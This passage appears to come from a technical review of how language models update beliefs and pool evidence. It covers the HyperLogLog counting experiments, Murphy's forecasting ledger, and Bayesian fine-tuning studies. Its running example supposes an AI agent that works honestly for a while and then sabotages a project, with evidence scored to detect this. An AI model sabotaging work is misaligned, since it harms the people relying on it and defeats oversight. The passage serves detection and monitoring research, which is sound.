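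A fixed alarm threshold on that score therefore becomes too lenient as the number of sources grows. The effect is stronger for a more reliable reader, because its silence is better evidence that nothing is wrong. In Wu's data, cases have from 1 to 25 sources. He derives a fix, which is to add calibrated weights for both reports and silences, but the system he measured still used points set by hand.

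The assumption that the hypothesis never changes can also fail. An agent may work honestly for 200 pages and then start sabotaging the project, so early signs of honesty are weak evidence about how it behaves at the end of the record. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses the usual sum for a fixed state. If the state can change, the method can weaken or shift the old odds before adding the next weight.

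### Moving the total outside the model

*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model improves when something else keeps the count. Its tasks, built from the Oolong texts, require the model to choose between two actions, such as "Handle Immediately" if more than 100 different users report an error and "Continue Monitoring" otherwise.

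Their counter is a small table of 2,048 numbers, based on an established method called HyperLogLog. A fixed formula turns each user's name into a string of bits that looks random. Some of the bits select a place in the table, and the program counts how many zeros the remaining bits start with. The table keeps the highest count for each place. Long runs of zeros are rare, so high numbers indicate that many different names have gone in. The typical error is about 1.04/√2,048, or 2.3%.

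Two properties make this useful for pooling. A repeated name produces the same bits and changes nothing, so duplicates don't count twice. Tables from separate segments of a text can also be combined exactly, by keeping the larger number in each place. Averages alone can't be combined exactly. The numbers 0 and 2 have an average of 1, as does the single number 1, but adding a 0 to each group gives averages of 2/3 and 1/2, so the old average isn't enough to work out the new one.

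Song and colleagues compared models that received the finished count with models that read the whole text, using the best of three prompts for reading:

| Tasks and method | Qwen 3.6 35B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| All 174 tasks, count supplied | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| All 174 tasks, reading the text | 31.0% | 43.1% |
| The 94 tasks that fit the context limit, count supplied | 96.8% | 100% |
| The 94 tasks that fit the context limit, reading the text | 57.4% | 79.8% |

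The gains were 39 and 20 points on the 94 tasks whose texts were short enough to read. This is a fairer comparison than all 174 tasks, where the gains of 61 and 56 points are inflated because the other 80 texts were too long to read and counted as wrong answers. When Qwen had to keep the count itself, it did little better than guessing between two actions, which would be right half the time.

On 1,200 tasks, both models also wrote programs to compute the exact answer, and the programs were right every time. With the approximate count, Qwen was right on 91.1% of the same tasks and Gemma on 99.3%, but the models needed only about two output tokens per task, compared with 1,260 for Qwen's programs and 209 for Gemma's. Even when Qwen received the exact count on the full set of 3,969 tasks, it chose the wrong action 7% of the time.

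The experiment tests only how models combine evidence, because the items came with names and labels and the models never had to find or judge a sign. The method also counts different items without weighing them. An ordinary list takes less space than the compact table until there are about 139 different items, so a record with fifty signs doesn't need the table. A program could list the signs with their weights and add each weight once. That would correctly handle the record in which two logging programs each recorded the same 25 signs, provided the model gave both entries for a sign the same name.

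### When the exact calculation does worse

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that replacing a model's update with an exact calculation often doesn't help. They compared several ways of having a model update its beliefs and measured the information processing gap, which is how far an update deviates from Bayes' rule. Some methods produced nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a heuristic that the model had learned. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the task than the nearly exact ones.

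Chen, Jörke and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities don't describe the world correctly. An exact calculation carries such errors straight into the answer.

The fifty signs of sabotage show how a less coherent method can give a more accurate answer. Suppose a model overestimates each sign's weight as 1.58 dB, twice the true value. An exact program adds these to 79 dB and puts the probability of sabotage above 99.9%. If the model instead combines the signs itself, and moves its belief only half as far as those weights imply, it reaches the correct 48% because the two errors cancel. Using a program for the addition would correct the underreaction but leave the exaggerated weights.

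A model's own updates can still make its beliefs worse. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), models often had better beliefs before they saw additional information than after it. Researchers should therefore compare both kinds of update with the prior alone to check whether the evidence helped.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, made that comparison for forecasts of real events. His forecaster searches the web, and at each step it writes out a probability along with the main evidence for and against. He then took the same search results and calculated explicit Bayesian updates from them. For each possible outcome, in a separate prompt, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if that outcome were true. The ratings gave the weights:

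weight = log[(rating if true + 0.5) / (rating if false + 0.5)]

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + α × sum of the weights

The number α shrinks every weight by the same factor, to allow for search results that repeat each other. Murphy tried different values and kept the best for each version. Converted from his own index to Brier scores, the results on 80 questions were:

| Method | Best α | Brier score |
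|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | | 0.136 |
| Explicit, each set of results rated without earlier evidence | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Explicit, summarized results rated in light of earlier evidence | 0.35 | 0.117 |
| Written update | | 0.088 |

The written update improved on the prior more than twice as much as the best explicit version did, even though Murphy chose α on the same questions he used for scoring, which favours the explicit versions. Rating each set of results without the earlier evidence, as a ledger does, was almost useless, and it worked best when the formula discarded 95% of the weight.

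Eighty questions are a small sample, and part of the gap may come from the difference in models, since the ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash while Murphy's main forecaster uses the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rating scale is also too coarse for weak evidence. A rating of 6 if the claim is true and 5 if it is false gives 0.73 dB, about the weight of one sign of sabotage, so a one-point error can nearly double a sign's weight or remove it. The model did even worse when asked for the log-ratio directly, exaggerating the weights and often getting their direction wrong.

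A single discount such as α also has the weakness of treating all evidence as equally repetitive. If the fifty signs were independent and correctly weighed, an α of 0.35 would reduce their total from 39.6 dB to 13.9 dB and the probability of sabotage from 48% to about 0.2%.

Scoring each finding separately can miss connections between them, as one of Murphy's examples shows. The model had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, its forecast stayed at 65% through several searches, then fell to 28% in the last step without any new search result. The model had connected its earlier findings that the page looked like an old static one and that the site's maps were images somebody would have to edit by hand. The name didn't appear in time. But the other four runs missed this connection, and the average forecast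 was 57%, so reading everything together doesn't guarantee that a model will notice what matters.

Murphy's results seem to contradict those of Chen, Zhao and colleagues, whose ledger usually did better than the model's own judgment. The most likely reason is that they compared the ledger with a different kind of judgment. In their baseline, the model reads all the evidence and answers in one pass, whereas Murphy's forecaster revises a written belief as it goes. Revising a written belief can itself improve forecasts. On questions from prediction markets, adding the written belief to the same search process lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. Gemini 3 Flash also improved, but GPT-5.4 didn't. The two ledgers also require different judgments, and it is probably easier for a model to judge how well evidence supports each answer than how typical a search result would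 be.

### Training on a Bayesian reasoner's guesses

Another approach is to train the model itself to update better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller. The traveller has hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each of five rounds, the assistant learns which flight the traveller wanted, which gives it a little more evidence about those preferences.

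An exact Bayesian program picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most language models hardly improved after the first round. Llama 3 70B, the best language model, went from 45% to 58%, while GPT-4.1 Mini went only from 40% to 42%.

The researchers then trained three small open models in two ways. One version of each learned to imitate an assistant that always knew the right flight. The other learned to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, where guessing gets 33%:

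| Task | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, after one round | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| Flights, after five rounds | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels, after five rounds | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping, after five rounds | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Training on Bayesian guesses, which were sometimes wrong, worked better than training on the right answers. After one round, the right flight depends partly on preferences that the traveller hasn't yet revealed, so a model trained on right answers has to imitate choices that the evidence can't explain. The Bayesian guess depends only on the evidence so far. Training on these guesses also worked better for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

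The skill carried over to hotels and shopping in models trained only on flights, although models trained directly on shopping did better at that task. With the biology data, training carried over much less well to new kinds of hypothesis. This may be because hotels and flights require the same inference from choices to preferences, while the value of a biological finding depends on facts about biology.

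With real people as travellers, the trained models did better than the exact Bayesian program they had learned to imitate. People's choices didn't always match their stated preferences, but the program assumed they would, so a careless choice could count heavily against the right preferences. This is another case of exact arithmetic with a wrong likelihood, and the error affected the models, which imitated the program imperfectly, less than the program itself.

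In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the training had changed inside these models, mainly Gemma. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program on 84% of recommendations, versus 69% for the version trained on right answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version.

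The researchers then decoded each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal numbers and gave them to a program that calculated the best flight exactly. For the Bayesian version, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so it was already using its beliefs nearly as well as possible and fell short of the ideal mostly because of the beliefs themselves. For the other version, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had information about the traveller that it wasn't using.

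To test whether the models' beliefs affected their choices, they inserted a different belief into the models' internal numbers. The Bayesian version then correctly changed or kept its recommendation in 77% of cases, giving equal weight to cases where it should change and cases where it shouldn't. The version trained on right answers did so in 52%, which is close to chance. To get the effect, they had to change the numbers across many tokens and several layers, which suggests that the model doesn't keep its belief in one place.

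A further test limited which parts of the text could pass information to each other. Agreement fell to 68% when the model had to gather all the rounds at once at the end, and to 56% when it had to pass a belief from round to round. Neither route fully explains the model's performance, but it seems to rely more on gathering the evidence afresh than on keeping a running total. This method may work for five rounds but fail for fifty, and neither paper tested the trained models on sequences that long.

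The choice of teacher matters too. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tested both Bayesian teachers and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's students had the lowest prediction error because its behaviour was the easiest to predict. But in a task that required working out a hidden circuit, Llama itself found the right answer within 18 turns in only 0.2% of cases. A student can therefore have a low training error because it has learned to imitate a poor teacher accurately.

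### Choosing a remedy

When a problem states all its probabilities, the model should write out the calculation or, if it is long, run code. The likelihoods are correct by definition, so exact arithmetic can only help. The models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* came close to the ideal answer this way without special training.

For a long list of similar items, such as thousands of log entries that may or may not report an error, the model should label each entry, and a program should remove duplicates and count the rest. The developer should then focus on checking the labels, because a model that wrongly flags 1% of 5,000 harmless entries adds 50 false errors, which accurate counting won't remove.

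Mixed real evidence has no such clear answer. Wu advises against splitting up the evidence when the sources are few, similar and undisputed, because a single prompt then works better and can relate the sources to each other. Splitting helps when the number of sources varies widely, some are much more reliable than others, and someone needs to know where a conclusion came from. An agent's record often fits that description, but the signs in it may also depend on one another in ways that scoring each one separately would miss.

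For such a record, a written belief that the model revises as it reads is probably the better starting point, since it did best in the only one of these comparisons that included it. A ledger can be run alongside it on the same evidence. Testing both on past cases with known outcomes can show which is more reliable for that kind of record, and whether either does better than the prior alone. If the two disagree about a new case, a reviewer can remove ledger entries one at a time to find which ones cause the disagreement, then read the pages those entries came from.
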